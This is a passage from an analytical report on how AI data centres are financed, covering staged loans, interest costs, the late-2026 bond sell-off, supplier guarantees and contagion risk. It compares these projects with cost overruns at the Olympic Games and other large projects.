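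Drawing the loan in stages also saves the borrower interest. If Anthropic's vehicle had drawn all $34.5 billion at once and the chips had arrived evenly over a year, half of the money would have been idle on average. At 6% interest, that would have cost about $1 billion, minus whatever the idle cash earned. A late building also costs the borrower less, since the loan for its chips can stay undrawn.

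*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that projects financed by debt often still have to secure their funding in advance, and that a long delay can force the parties to renegotiate or make the deal collapse. Loans for buildings are also harder to pay out in stages. Investors supplied the construction money for Anthropic's five sites upfront, so the $3.2 billion borrowed for Lake Mariner costs about $250 million a year in interest, whether or not Fluidstack has started to pay rent.

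When a borrower draws a loan in stages, lenders must keep the undrawn money available without earning full interest on it. The Paypers reports that some investors turned down the Anthropic deal for this reason.

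## How borrowing raises costs and spreads risk

When interest rates rise, the yearly payments on a cluster rise too, even if chips and buildings cost the same as before, because a higher required return raises the capital recovery factor. The table below assumes that a company borrows all $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power and repays the loan for the hardware over five and a half years and the loan for the buildings over 14, the lifespans that match Epoch AI's factors. Anthropic's A2 and B lenders charge 5.75% and 8.5%. The table's highest rate, 17%, is close to the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in December 2026.

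| Interest rate | Interest in the first year | Yearly payments, including repayment | Yearly cost with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | $2.2 billion | $6.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 8.5% | $3.2 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 17% | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $10.8 billion |

Moving from the lowest rate to the highest adds about $3 billion, or 39%, to the yearly cost of an identical site. Yearly payments rise by less than the first year's interest does, because interest shrinks as the company repays the loan. Each percentage point adds $380 million in interest in the first year, so a 1.5-point rise costs about as much as the site's electricity. Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year already includes a return of about 9%, so this interest is not an additional cost.

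Few companies borrow the whole price of a site, and fewer pay 17% interest, but interest is already a large expense for the most indebted. CoreWeave paid $640 million in interest in the second quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue and 140% more than a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. The company expected to pay $860 million to $940 million in the next quarter. Oracle's interest rose by 55% in a year, to $1.43 billion a quarter.

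### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In October 2026 investors began selling AI companies' bonds along with their shares, because they doubted that the spending would pay off soon enough. Reuters measured how much spreads had widened in three months on 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033, in an analysis CNA published on 2 December. A spread is the interest a borrower pays above a safe benchmark, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

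| Borrowers | Median rise in spread, basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Large cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

Companies that sold bonds in the spring still pay the rate they agreed then, so the wider spreads mainly affect new borrowing. On $12 billion of construction debt, 118 basis points comes to about $140 million a year, less than 2% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt. An extra 18 basis points on all $279 billion of bonds that the large cloud companies have sold in 2026 would cost them $0.5 billion a year, a small amount for companies of their size.

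The groups diverged because their lenders are repaid from different sources. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can repay their bonds from businesses they had before the AI boom. A data-centre project spends most of its money before it collects any rent, so its lenders need the builders to finish on time and the tenant to still be solvent when they do. Oracle also has a large, established business, but its debt is far higher than the cash it generates.

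The tenant seems to matter a great deal to lenders. Spreads rose by 61 basis points on bonds for Black Pearl Compute, which leases its data centre to Amazon, and by 290 on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave leases. The two projects may differ in other ways, but the gap fits lenders' usual concern with who pays the rent. Delays matter too. In late November S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds because late power lines had pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

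Some borrowing costs had risen before October. In April the developer QTS sold $4.6 billion of bonds for a Georgia site leased to Microsoft, at 5.7%, and investors sought to buy almost three times that amount. By August QTS was paying 7.2% on new debt, according to Xataka's *Wall Street está haciendo con la deuda de los centros de datos*. The April bonds mature after Microsoft's lease ends, so their holders depend on QTS finding another tenant in the 2030s.

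CoreWeave's problems are the most severe. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous*, the yield on its five-year bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, when the price of default insurance implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default within five years. That probably overstates what investors expect, because the insurance sellers also charge for bearing the risk. By December, yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were around 17.5%.

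CoreWeave responded that it planned to avoid unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027. It expected its next loan, secured on Nvidia chips, to carry an interest rate of 7% to 7.5% and to cover more than 90% of the cost of the equipment. On a $10 billion purchase, the secured loan would save about $1 billion in the first year. That saving comes partly at the expense of unsecured lenders, because each secured loan gives someone else the first claim on more of the company's chips. Holders of its ordinary bonds could then recover less in a bankruptcy, which is one reason they want such high yields.

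Even secured loans have become somewhat more expensive. *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, an investor's newsletter by abhcm, reports that CoreWeave's cost of borrowing against equipment fell in less than three years from about 15% to a low of under 6% in March 2026. The rate on the new loan would reverse a small part of that fall.

### Long debts and short-lived chips

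When a chip loan outlasts the first customer's contract, repayment depends on what the old chips can still earn. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). For those two years, the company has to renew its contracts or find new customers at whatever old hardware rents for by then.

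Suppose a company borrows $90 for every $100 of chips, repays the loan in equal parts over five years, and has a customer contract for only three. When the contract ends, the company still owes $36. If the chips lose 28% of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, selling them would raise $37, just enough to cover the debt. At 40% a year, the sale would raise only $22, and at 15% it would raise $61. A modest difference in how fast the chips lose value can therefore determine whether the loan is safe.

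The best evidence that chips lose value slowly comes from Nvidia's report of higher rents on older chips and FactSet's finding on second-hand prices. But there is a shortage, so almost any borrower can find customers and lenders hardly need their collateral. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches there, argues that faster chips displace a GPU every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. He warns that if several large AI developers stopped paying at once, a flood of second-hand chips would push down the price.

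The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Rents show what an old chip earns while computing is scarce, and Hepp's warning concerns what it would sell for in a slump, a price the market has not yet tested.

Nvidia has given CoreWeave some protection against a fall in demand. In September 2025 it agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, through early 2032. The deal's value is less than a fifth of CoreWeave's $35.6 billion of debt.

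### When suppliers fund their customers

Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier provides money or credit to a customer who then buys from it. In the simplest case, a chip maker buys $1 billion of shares in a start-up, which spends all the money on the chip maker's products. At Nvidia's margin, those products cost about $250 million to make. The chip maker reports $1 billion of revenue and $750 million of gross profit, although no money has come in from anyone else. In effect, it has exchanged products that cost about $250 million to make for shares that may turn out to be worth more than $1 billion or nothing.

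Cloud companies can also finance the customers who buy their computing. According to Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, reportedly much of it as credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. OpenAI spent the credits on training models, and Microsoft recorded the usage as cloud revenue. Lee argues that the financing therefore creates part of the apparent demand for computing.

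It is hard to say how much of the demand for computing comes from customers that cloud companies and GPU makers have funded themselves. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, counted more than $100 billion of stakes held by the largest cloud companies and GPU makers in AI developers and cloud start-ups. The five hyperscalers spent more than five times as much on capex in the first nine months of 2026. Outside customers also pay AI developers large sums. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, according to Epoch AI. Some of those customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, but most of this demand can't be an accounting effect.

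Besides buying shares, Nvidia now offers to cover part of the loss if chips sell for less than expected, for up to 25% of a project, and in some deals it takes a share of the cloud revenue that the chips produce (Perera, 2026, *THE CONTINUITY STACK*). Perera judges these arrangements by whether businesses, governments and consumers end up paying enough for the services. If they do, the borrowers repay their loans and Nvidia's guarantee costs it nothing.

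If they don't, the supplier sells fewer chips, its shares in customers fall in value, and lenders call on its guarantees, all at once. Hepp compares Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt on Anthropic's chips, to the bond insurers that backed mortgage securities before 2008 and failed to cope when many of those securities lost value together. Bond investors seem to share some of his concern. Among the five chip makers Reuters examined, Broadcom had the highest median spread, at 123 basis points.

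Circular financing probably raises prices as well as risk. It lets companies that couldn't otherwise pay for chips compete for them during a shortage, which helps suppliers keep their prices and margins high.

### How a missed payment spreads

Suppose an AI developer owes a neocloud $100 million a month. Out of that, the neocloud pays $60 million to the lenders on its chips and $30 million in rent to the owner of a data centre, who needs $25 million of the rent for payments on a construction loan. One month the developer pays only half its bill. If the chip lenders have the first claim on the neocloud's income, they take all $50 million. The building's owner receives nothing and can't pay its own lenders, who had never dealt with the developer. A guarantee of the rent, like the one Google gave for Anthropic's sites, would cover the missing rent so the owner could still pay them.

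In *Clouds of Credit*, Van Nieuwerburgh and Su (2026) study such chains across the industry. According to Market Business News, they mapped the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among firms whose contracts link their payments, then modelled an expansion in which debt pays for nearly 60% of the cost. They simulated a bad outcome in which AI raises productivity very little, first letting missed payments spread between the key firms and then preventing that spread. Private losses were about 30% lower when missed payments could not spread.

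Spillovers thus turn every $70 of losses into $100, but most of the damage occurs without them because weak demand hurts all these companies at once. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also find that shareholders' money provides a substantial cushion for existing loans, though it shrinks as the modelled expansion adds debt. They don't estimate how likely the bad outcome is.

Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), starts from the lenders' side and argues that long-term contracts have come to work almost like credit. A signed contract raises the value of the company that holds it, which lets the company borrow more to pay for more infrastructure. If investors begin to doubt the contracts, the process reverses.

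| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for projects and data centres | $250 billion |
| Private credit (his own estimate) | $200 billion |
| Securities backed by infrastructure and other assets | $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist cloud companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

Hepp calculates that in a severe downturn, AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value and lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion in the table. He expects strong companies to keep paying. If the hyperscalers' bonds suffered no losses, the rest of the debt would lose 11% to 26%. Private-credit funds would take the first losses, followed by the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks would lose less because their loans are usually repaid first. These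 figures illustrate a scenario rather than a forecast, and they leave out supplier guarantees, which Hepp could not measure reliably.

The largest obligations are guarantees and future rents. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes Barr as putting the debt of the seven largest AI companies at more than $800 billion by the end of 2026, and their other obligations, such as guarantees and leases that haven't started, at over $3 trillion. In November, the European Central Bank counted $4.5 trillion of commitments for the companies on the Federal Reserve's list plus Anthropic.

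Neither total is a sum of expected losses. The $3 trillion is the most the companies could owe on paper, and it includes guarantees that lenders may never use and rent for buildings the companies will occupy. The European figure may also count some chips twice, because it could include both Anthropic's lease payments and Broadcom's guarantee of them. The totals are still a useful measure of how much depends on a few companies. According to The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026), the Federal Reserve's report says that the largest firms may absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, but that their exposure may be much larger than their balance sheets suggest.

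Losses could spread even if no borrower missed a payment. Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, argues that a cut in the largest companies' spending plans would be enough to make investors mark down several apparently unrelated holdings. S&P lowered its outlook to negative on both Meta and the financing vehicles behind the company's data centres in Louisiana and El Paso. An investor who held Meta's own bonds and both sets of project bonds had three investments that all depended on Meta.

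American banks are more vulnerable than Hepp's ranking of losses might suggest. The largest have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*. They also lend to private-credit firms, as Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* notes, so private-credit losses could reach them indirectly.

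The economist Jason Furman doubts that an AI bust would become another 2008. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) reports that American household debt is 66% of GDP, down from a peak of 98%, and that large banks hold capital of about 13%. Some measures are worse than in 2007, including business debt and the value of the stock market relative to the economy. Furman also finds the widespread nervousness reassuring, since worried lenders tend to be careful. The sell-off supports this argument, because investors distinguished sharply between Amazon's landlord and CoreWeave's. Hepp agrees that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely, and expects losses to appear slowly as failed refinancings, restructured loans and delayed projects.

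### Does finance limit growth?

In August 2026, before the sell-off, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. It also expected successful deals to make later ones larger and cheaper.

So far, later deals have been larger but not cheaper. SpaceX raised about $44 billion against Nvidia chips in November, during the sell-off and without a supplier's guarantee, but its senior lenders charged 8.26%. Companies can still borrow, although some lenders have become reluctant and some companies have shelved bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The article also reports Moody's warning that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029.

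High interest rates alone would not stop a company from building a site it expects to fill. At 17%, a gigawatt costs about $10.8 billion a year. Huang says a gigawatt earns about $40 billion, and even half of that would comfortably cover the cost. Lenders ask for 17% mostly because they doubt the borrower will keep its customers.

Money did seem to limit growth when the expansion at Abilene was dropped. According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), the financing was in place, but OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed and the deal could not accommodate the change. OpenAI could no longer make the commitment that the loans depended on. Microsoft then leased the neighbouring site, so the episode limited OpenAI's growth much more than the industry's.

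IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) calls Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan an admission that spending has outgrown what customers can or will finance conventionally. Epoch AI also accepts that young AI companies need help from suppliers, but it sees that help as a way to bring in more lenders, while IEEE ComSoc sees it as a way to prolong spending that demand doesn't justify. The sell-off can't show which view is right, because lenders would be expected to prefer borrowers with strong backers in either case.

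The backers' own financial strength becomes more important. Huang says Nvidia could guarantee up to $125 billion under the plan, according to Asianet Newsable. That is close to the $127 billion of free cash flow Nvidia generated in the year to July 2026, when chip sales were booming. In a slump, Nvidia would generate much less.

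## Comparison with the Olympic Games and other public events

Olympic hosts have a long record of overspending, which researchers have measured in more detail than overspending on AI sites. But the Games are much smaller projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) gives usable cost figures for 29 Summer and Winter Games since 1964, which total about $175 billion in 2022 dollars. Amazon expects to spend more than that on capital projects in 2026 alone. Paris 2024 cost $8.7 billion, about as much as a quarter of a gigawatt of AI data centre.

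### What the Oxford figures measure

Alexander Budzier and Bent Flyvbjerg, who study large projects at the University of Oxford, looked at all 34 Games from 1960 to 2024 and could calculate a cost overrun for 23. They count the organisers' cost of staging the event, including staff, transport, technology and security, as well as the construction of venues, athletes' villages and the media centre. They leave out roads, railways, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves.

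Budzier and Flyvbjerg compare the final cost of each Games with the budget in the host city's bid file. Bid budgets don't allow for inflation, so the researchers remove it from the final cost using each country's GDP deflator (a measure of price changes across the whole economy).

By this measure, all 23 Games ran over budget. The average overrun was 159% and the median 118%, and 13 Games cost more than twice their bid. Hosts usually set aside 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. Going by past Games, a host would need to add 118% to its bid for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 273% for an 80% chance.

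Budzier and Flyvbjerg also report that the last three Summer Games cost $51 billion and ran 185% over budget. Those must be London, Rio and Tokyo, whose overruns of 76%, 352% and 128% average 185%. The $51 billion total uses a cost of $10.6 billion for Tokyo that appears only in a note. Using the main table's $13.7 billion instead brings the total to $54 billion.

The Games have also become more expensive in real terms. Paris in 2024 cost two thirds more than Sydney in 2000, with almost the same number of athletes and 329 events instead of 300. Costs did not rise steadily between the two, since Athens cost $3.1 billion and Rio $23.6 billion, but the upward trend since the 1960s is statistically significant even per athlete and without the two most extreme Games. AI companies are spending more mostly because they are buying more computing, whereas host cities are mostly paying more for a similar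 event.

The budgets in Olympic bids have fallen since about 2010, but the cost of the Games has not. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that optimism and politics explain this, and cite research showing that the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which awards the Games, pressed Tokyo's organisers to publish budgets below experts' forecasts.

### Milan–Cortina and Los Angeles

In 2024, with two years of preparation left, Budzier and Flyvbjerg estimated the cost of the 2026 Winter Games in Milan and Cortina at 78% above the bid in real terms. The budget for staging the event later rose from €1.4 billion to €1.7 billion, according to MaltaSport's *IOC does not agree footing the Milano Cortina 2026 bill*. The state spent a further $3.5 billion on infrastructure, according to The Independent's *Winter Olympics cost significantly more than expected after 'difficult' challenges, CEO admits*.

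The organisers still ended up at least €310 million short. Deseret News (2026), citing an Italian newspaper, attributes €230 million of the gap to construction delays, especially at the Milan ice hockey arena, and €80 million to low revenue. Monaci reports in *After the Winter Olympics* that the IOC refused to help and that prosecutors are investigating the extra money granted to the arena.

Los Angeles bid $5.3 billion for the 2028 Games, in 2016 dollars. In 2019 the organisers raised the figure to $6.9 billion, mostly because they had begun to include expected inflation up to the years when they would spend the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estimated cost of 2028 Los Angeles Olympics jumps to $6.9 billion* (2019). Using a budget of $6.8 billion, Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculated that the cost was 5% below the bid after inflation and that these could become the first Games to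 finish under budget.

The budget has since reached $7.26 billion, according to Valora Analitik's *Los Ángeles 2028 acumula pérdidas por US$595 millones y enciende las alarmas*. That is about 1% above the bid after the same inflation adjustment. The budget excludes most policing costs. The city's police chief now expects security to cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion, of which Congress has approved $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police price tag for L.A.'s '28 Summer Olympics could hit $4 billion* (2026).

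The Los Angeles organisers' finances are probably better than their accounts make them look. *L.A. Olympics organizing committee discloses $595 million deficit in new tax filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the committee can't record most ticket and sponsorship money as revenue until the Games take place. It already has more than $2 billion of commercial contracts. If the Games lose money, Los Angeles pays the first $270 million, California the next $270 million, and Los Angeles any further losses, according to *Los líderes de Los Ángeles exigen respuestas sobre el déficit presupuestario* (Infobae, 2026).

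### How Paris ran 115%, 25% or 1% over

The Oxford study puts the cost of the Paris Olympics 115% over the bid after inflation, while the credit-rating firm S&P Global Ratings puts it about 25% over (both cited in Prakash, *What does it take to host a successful Olympics?*, 2024). The S&P figure seems to combine two estimates that The Star's *Paris' lean Olympics won't blow any budgets* (2024) reports separately. Infrastructure, at €4.5 billion, was 37% above a 2016 projection, and operations, at €4.4 billion, were 15% above a 2019 estimate. These percentages imply original estimates of about €3.3 billion and €3.8 billion. The total of €8.9 billion is 25% more than their sum, before adjusting for inflation.

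The Oxford baseline is much lower, at €3.6 billion. But the organisers put the winning bid at €6.8 billion (Anchorage Daily News, 2024), and €3.6 billion is about the size of either half of the project, the organising committee or the venues and villages. *Les Jeux olympiques et paralympiques de Paris 2024*, by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), reports that the bid allowed €3.8 billion, in 2024 prices, for the organising committee. A 2018 plan allowed €3.4 billion, in 2016 prices, for venues and villages.

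The Oxford study therefore appears to compare the cost of both halves with the budget for one. With €6.8 billion as the baseline and Budzier and Flyvbjerg's inflation adjustment, the overrun falls from 115% to about 13%. This correction is rough because the organisers' figure may cover slightly different items.

Narrower measures give different results. Solideo, the public agency that supervised construction, finished 1% above its 2018 budget in constant prices. But public money outside that budget rose from €176 million to €484 million, partly to cover rising costs on particular projects, so the cost of the whole construction programme rose by 21%. The athletes' villages, which were 67% privately financed, cost about 13% more than planned after inflation, according to the French Senate.

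| Source | What the figure covers | Baseline | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg | Whole Games, after inflation | Bid of €3.6 billion | 115% |
| Organisers' bid figure | Whole Games, before inflation | Bid of €6.8 billion | 29% |
| S&P | Whole Games, before inflation | Estimates from 2016 and 2019 | 25% |
| Cour des comptes | Construction, after inflation | 2018 plan | 21% |
| Cour des comptes | Organising committee | Bid, in 2024 prices | 18% |
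| Sénat | Athletes' villages, after inflation | 2018 estimate | 13% |
| Cour des comptes | Solideo's own budget, after inflation | 2018 plan | 1% |
| Cour des comptes | State security operations | Government figure for the 2024 budget | 620% |

The Paris Games probably ran 10% to 30% over budget when costs are counted consistently, which is good by Olympic standards, but the figures for the whole Games leave out most of the state's security costs. France's court of auditors puts total public spending at €6.65 billion, including work to make the Seine fit for swimming. The organisers objected that some of this spending began before the Games and will continue after them, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *France's court of auditors estimates $6.8 billion public spending* (2025).

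Correcting Paris alone would lower the Oxford average only from 159% to about 155%. The error would matter much more if other bids had the same problem. Early figures can also be too low. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) put Rio's overrun at 51%, but later data raised it to 352%.

### Why hosts overspend

*Regression to the tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2021) attributes the overruns to six features of the Games. One is that a host can rarely back out. Denver is the only city to have done so after winning a bid, giving up the 1976 Winter Games after a referendum.

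A host can't normally postpone the opening either, so it has to spend more when work falls behind. The pandemic did delay the Tokyo Games by a year, at great expense. In Paris, the price of building work rose sharply after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and the Cour des comptes found that the deadline kept project owners from spreading the extra cost over a longer period. Speeding up and adapting the renovation of the Grand Palais for the Games added €57 million to its cost. Not every project connected with an event has to be finished before it opens, though. In Italy, only 42 of 98 Olympic projects had completion dates before the opening ceremony, and the last is due in 2033, according to lavialibera.

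The host also promises to cover any cost overrun, which Flyvbjerg et al. call a blank cheque. The IOC sets many of the requirements and shares in the revenue but pays for none of the overrun. Flyvbjerg et al. propose that the IOC bear at least 10% of overruns, so that it has a reason to keep costs down.

The requirements leave little room for savings, because sports federations set detailed standards for every event. Reserves are usually too small to make up for this. London set aside 4.3% and ran 76% over budget. Hosts also bid seven to eleven years ahead, often when their economy is doing well, and a recession, a jump in steel prices or a terrorist attack that raises security costs can follow before the Games open. Almost every host is also inexperienced, because the Games keep moving to cities that have never held them or held them too long ago to have kept the expertise.

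These explanations are plausible, but nearly all the Games share the six causes, so listing them can't show how much each one contributes. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concede that explanations of the mechanism behind this kind of statistical pattern are likely to be partly speculative.

### Why the average misleads

The pattern they describe is a power law, in which extreme outcomes are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, so many people are 10% taller than average and nobody is twice as tall. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same proportion each time the size doubles. One of the fits to 19 Games up to 2016 gives:

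chance that the Games cost at least *x* times the bid ≈ (1.015 ÷ *x*)^1.2

The exponent, here 1.2, determines how quickly the chance falls as *x* rises. The chance that a Games costs at least three times its bid is about 27%. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the chance by about 0.44, which gives about 12% for six times the bid and 5% for twelve times. Other fits give exponents up to 1.7, which make extreme overruns less likely. In the data, six of the 19 Games cost at least three times their bid, and one of them, Montreal in 1976, cost more than six times its bid.

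If the exponent is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite average but an infinite variance. The average of a small sample is then unreliable, because a single extreme case can change it greatly. The 19 overruns average 172%. Without Montreal's 720%, the average would be 142%, and if the next Games matched Montreal, it would be 200%. The authors estimate that the true average is between 172% and 746%, and warn that a new record will eventually be set. They call this "regression to the tail". A planner who budgets for the average overrun would be unprepared for the largest overruns, which do the most damage.

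The evidence for a power law is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A lognormal curve, which also has many extreme values but a finite average and variance, fits the data about as well, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish between the two. The lognormal fit gives a true average of 169%, almost the same as the sample average. The high estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Lowering it from 1.20 to 1.14 in the simple formula raises the average cost from about 6 to 8.5 times the bid. The summary also describes the average as infinite, but the paper's exponents imply that it is finite.

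The two Oxford papers are also hard to reconcile. In 2021 Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that extreme values made it impossible to establish trends reliably. In 2024, with data from only a few more Games, Budzier and Flyvbjerg reported that overruns fell until 2008 and have risen since. They used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extremes, but the turning point is the Beijing Games, and they had earlier said that Beijing's 2% overrun might be less reliable than other countries' figures. Using the GDP deflator to adjust for inflation is another weakness. When construction prices rise faster than prices in general, the difference counts as an overrun even if the organisers waste nothing.

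Other researchers now dispute the size of the overruns more than their existence. Holger Preuss and colleagues found that every organising committee since 1972 had balanced its budget, but their figures left out the cost of venues. Preuss later agreed that all Games have overruns but continued to dispute their size and causes.

### Which causes apply to AI sites

Haste affects AI sites almost as much as it affects the Games, because opening late is expensive. But the owner of an AI site can accept a delay if hurrying would cost more than waiting, while an Olympic host can't, because a stadium that opens a month late is useless for the Games.

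Some developers of AI data centres, such as the former cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf, are inexperienced, but Amazon and Microsoft have been building data centres for many years. Even first-time developers can repeat a design. Abilene has eight similar buildings filled with identical racks. This is close to what Budzier and Flyvbjerg recommend for the Games, which is that organisers reuse standard parts and learn from each repetition. Savings from this repetition are not yet visible in Abilene's prices, though, and each new generation of chips changes the cooling and power that a hall needs.

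AI data centers have much shorter planning periods than the Olympics. Sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so there is less time for a recession or a change of government to disrupt the budget. But some prices, such as that of high-bandwidth memory, can change drastically even in that time. An owner who fixes the price of chips early avoids much of this risk.

AI infrastructure mostly avoids the Olympic blank cheque, because the companies that decide what to build usually bear the cost. Private money doesn't guarantee a fixed price, as the Paris villages show, but it gives someone a strong reason to resist expensive changes. Some financing deals are closer to the Olympic arrangement, such as TeraWulf's promise to finish its buildings at any cost and Meta's guarantee for its Louisiana site, though both companies have far more control over the spending than a host city has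 over the IOC's requirements. The public could still pay part of the bill if power plants outlast the sites they serve.

The option to stop is probably the most important difference. The Australian state of Victoria cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games in July 2023, after the expected cost of the 12-day event had reportedly risen from A$2.6 billion to between A$6 billion and A$7 billion. AI companies can also stop partway, because they build and borrow in stages. OpenAI dropped the expansion near Abilene without losing the buildings already there. An owner can also open a site with fewer chips than planned, whereas an Olympic host can't drop major events such as swimming.

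Cancelling a project early limits losses, but it also makes overrun statistics look better. Victoria's event never had a final cost, so it could not appear in a table like Oxford's. If AI companies abandon the projects whose costs rise fastest, the sites they finish will make the industry's planning look more accurate than it was.

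## Comparison with dams, nuclear plants and other large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg started a database in the 1990s with 258 transport projects. It now holds more than 16,000 projects of 25 types, including the Olympic Games, from 136 countries and as far back as 1910. In their 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner found that 91.5% of the projects ran over budget, over schedule or both, and that the mean cost overrun was 62%, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Only 0.5% met their forecasts for cost, time and benefits.

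### Overruns by type

The overruns below exclude inflation and are measured against the last budget before final approval, so they are conservative. *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* (Friedemann) quotes the book at length, and *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* (Lin) lists more of its figures. The average overruns for rail and roads come from an older sample in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014).

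| Project type | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| IT | 73% |
| Rail | 45% |
| Roads | 20% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, shows that half of the hydroelectric projects in its data overran their budgets by more than 34%, and a fifth by more than 104%. Dams also took 45% longer than planned on average.

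The mean cost overrun of 73% is a poor guide to a typical IT project. According to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, and those overran by 447% on average. They add 80 percentage points to the mean (0.18 × 447), so the other 82% must have finished about 9% under budget on average. Among nuclear plants, about 55% overran by at least half, by 204% on average, and the same arithmetic implies that the rest still overran by about 17% on average.

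*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a newer study of 23 project types, found the same contrast. Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild* that only 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear projects. The study concludes that IT is the only type whose overruns follow a power law so extreme that it has no finite average. If so, the 73% average could change considerably as projects with extreme overruns are added to the database.

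Data centres are not among the 25 project types in Flyvbjerg's research. Its IT projects are mostly new software and information systems for organisations, so they are not a close match for an AI site, even though most of the site's money goes on computers. Percival lists unclear goals and staff who resist new ways of working among the usual explanations for overruns on IT projects, but neither is much of a problem for a company that orders thousands of identical racks.

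Wind and solar farms may be a better comparison for AI sites than dams or nuclear plants. Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects* attributes their small overruns to repetition, and AI sites share both that repetition and their short building times. In Flyvbjerg's data on large construction projects, each extra year of construction is associated with 4.64 more percentage points of overrun. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found a similar 4.2 points for public-sector IT. At the construction rate, a two-year site would overrun by 37 percentage points less than a ten-year dam, but part of the association probably exists because projects in trouble take longer.

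Haste could reduce this advantage. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* attributes extreme overruns to one-off designs and rushed decisions. AI developers mostly avoid one-off designs, but their hurry to open sites puts them at risk of rushed decisions.

### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to optimism and deliberate underestimation. Optimistic planners base budgets on the best case, even when they know similar projects went badly. Deliberate underestimation helps a project win approval. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote after retiring that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

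Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, disputed this account in 2018. They argued that overruns come mainly from changes of scope and from complexity, and that there was no evidence of systematic deception. They also objected that the original sample of 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general, and that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns. They preferred to measure from the budget at contract signing, when planners know more about the job.

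Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that only the budget at the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They conceded that their sample was unrepresentative but thought it probably understated overruns, because managers of failed projects have reasons to hide their figures. They also cited one of Love's own studies, in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects overran even when measured from the contract.

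They accept that scope changes cause overruns but see bias as the root cause, because planners know from experience that plans grow and still budget too little for it. They support this with a statistical test. If overruns came from honest mistakes, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, yet 86% of the transport projects overran. Random error would produce such a lopsided result less than one time in a thousand.

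That test rules out symmetrical errors, but unbiased estimates can still produce lopsided ones. Suppose two projects will each cost $1 billion, and honest planners estimate one at $1.2 billion and the other at $0.8 billion. If the board approves only the one that looks cheaper, that project will overrun its estimate by 25%, although the estimates were right on average. Many things can also raise a project's cost, but few can lower it.

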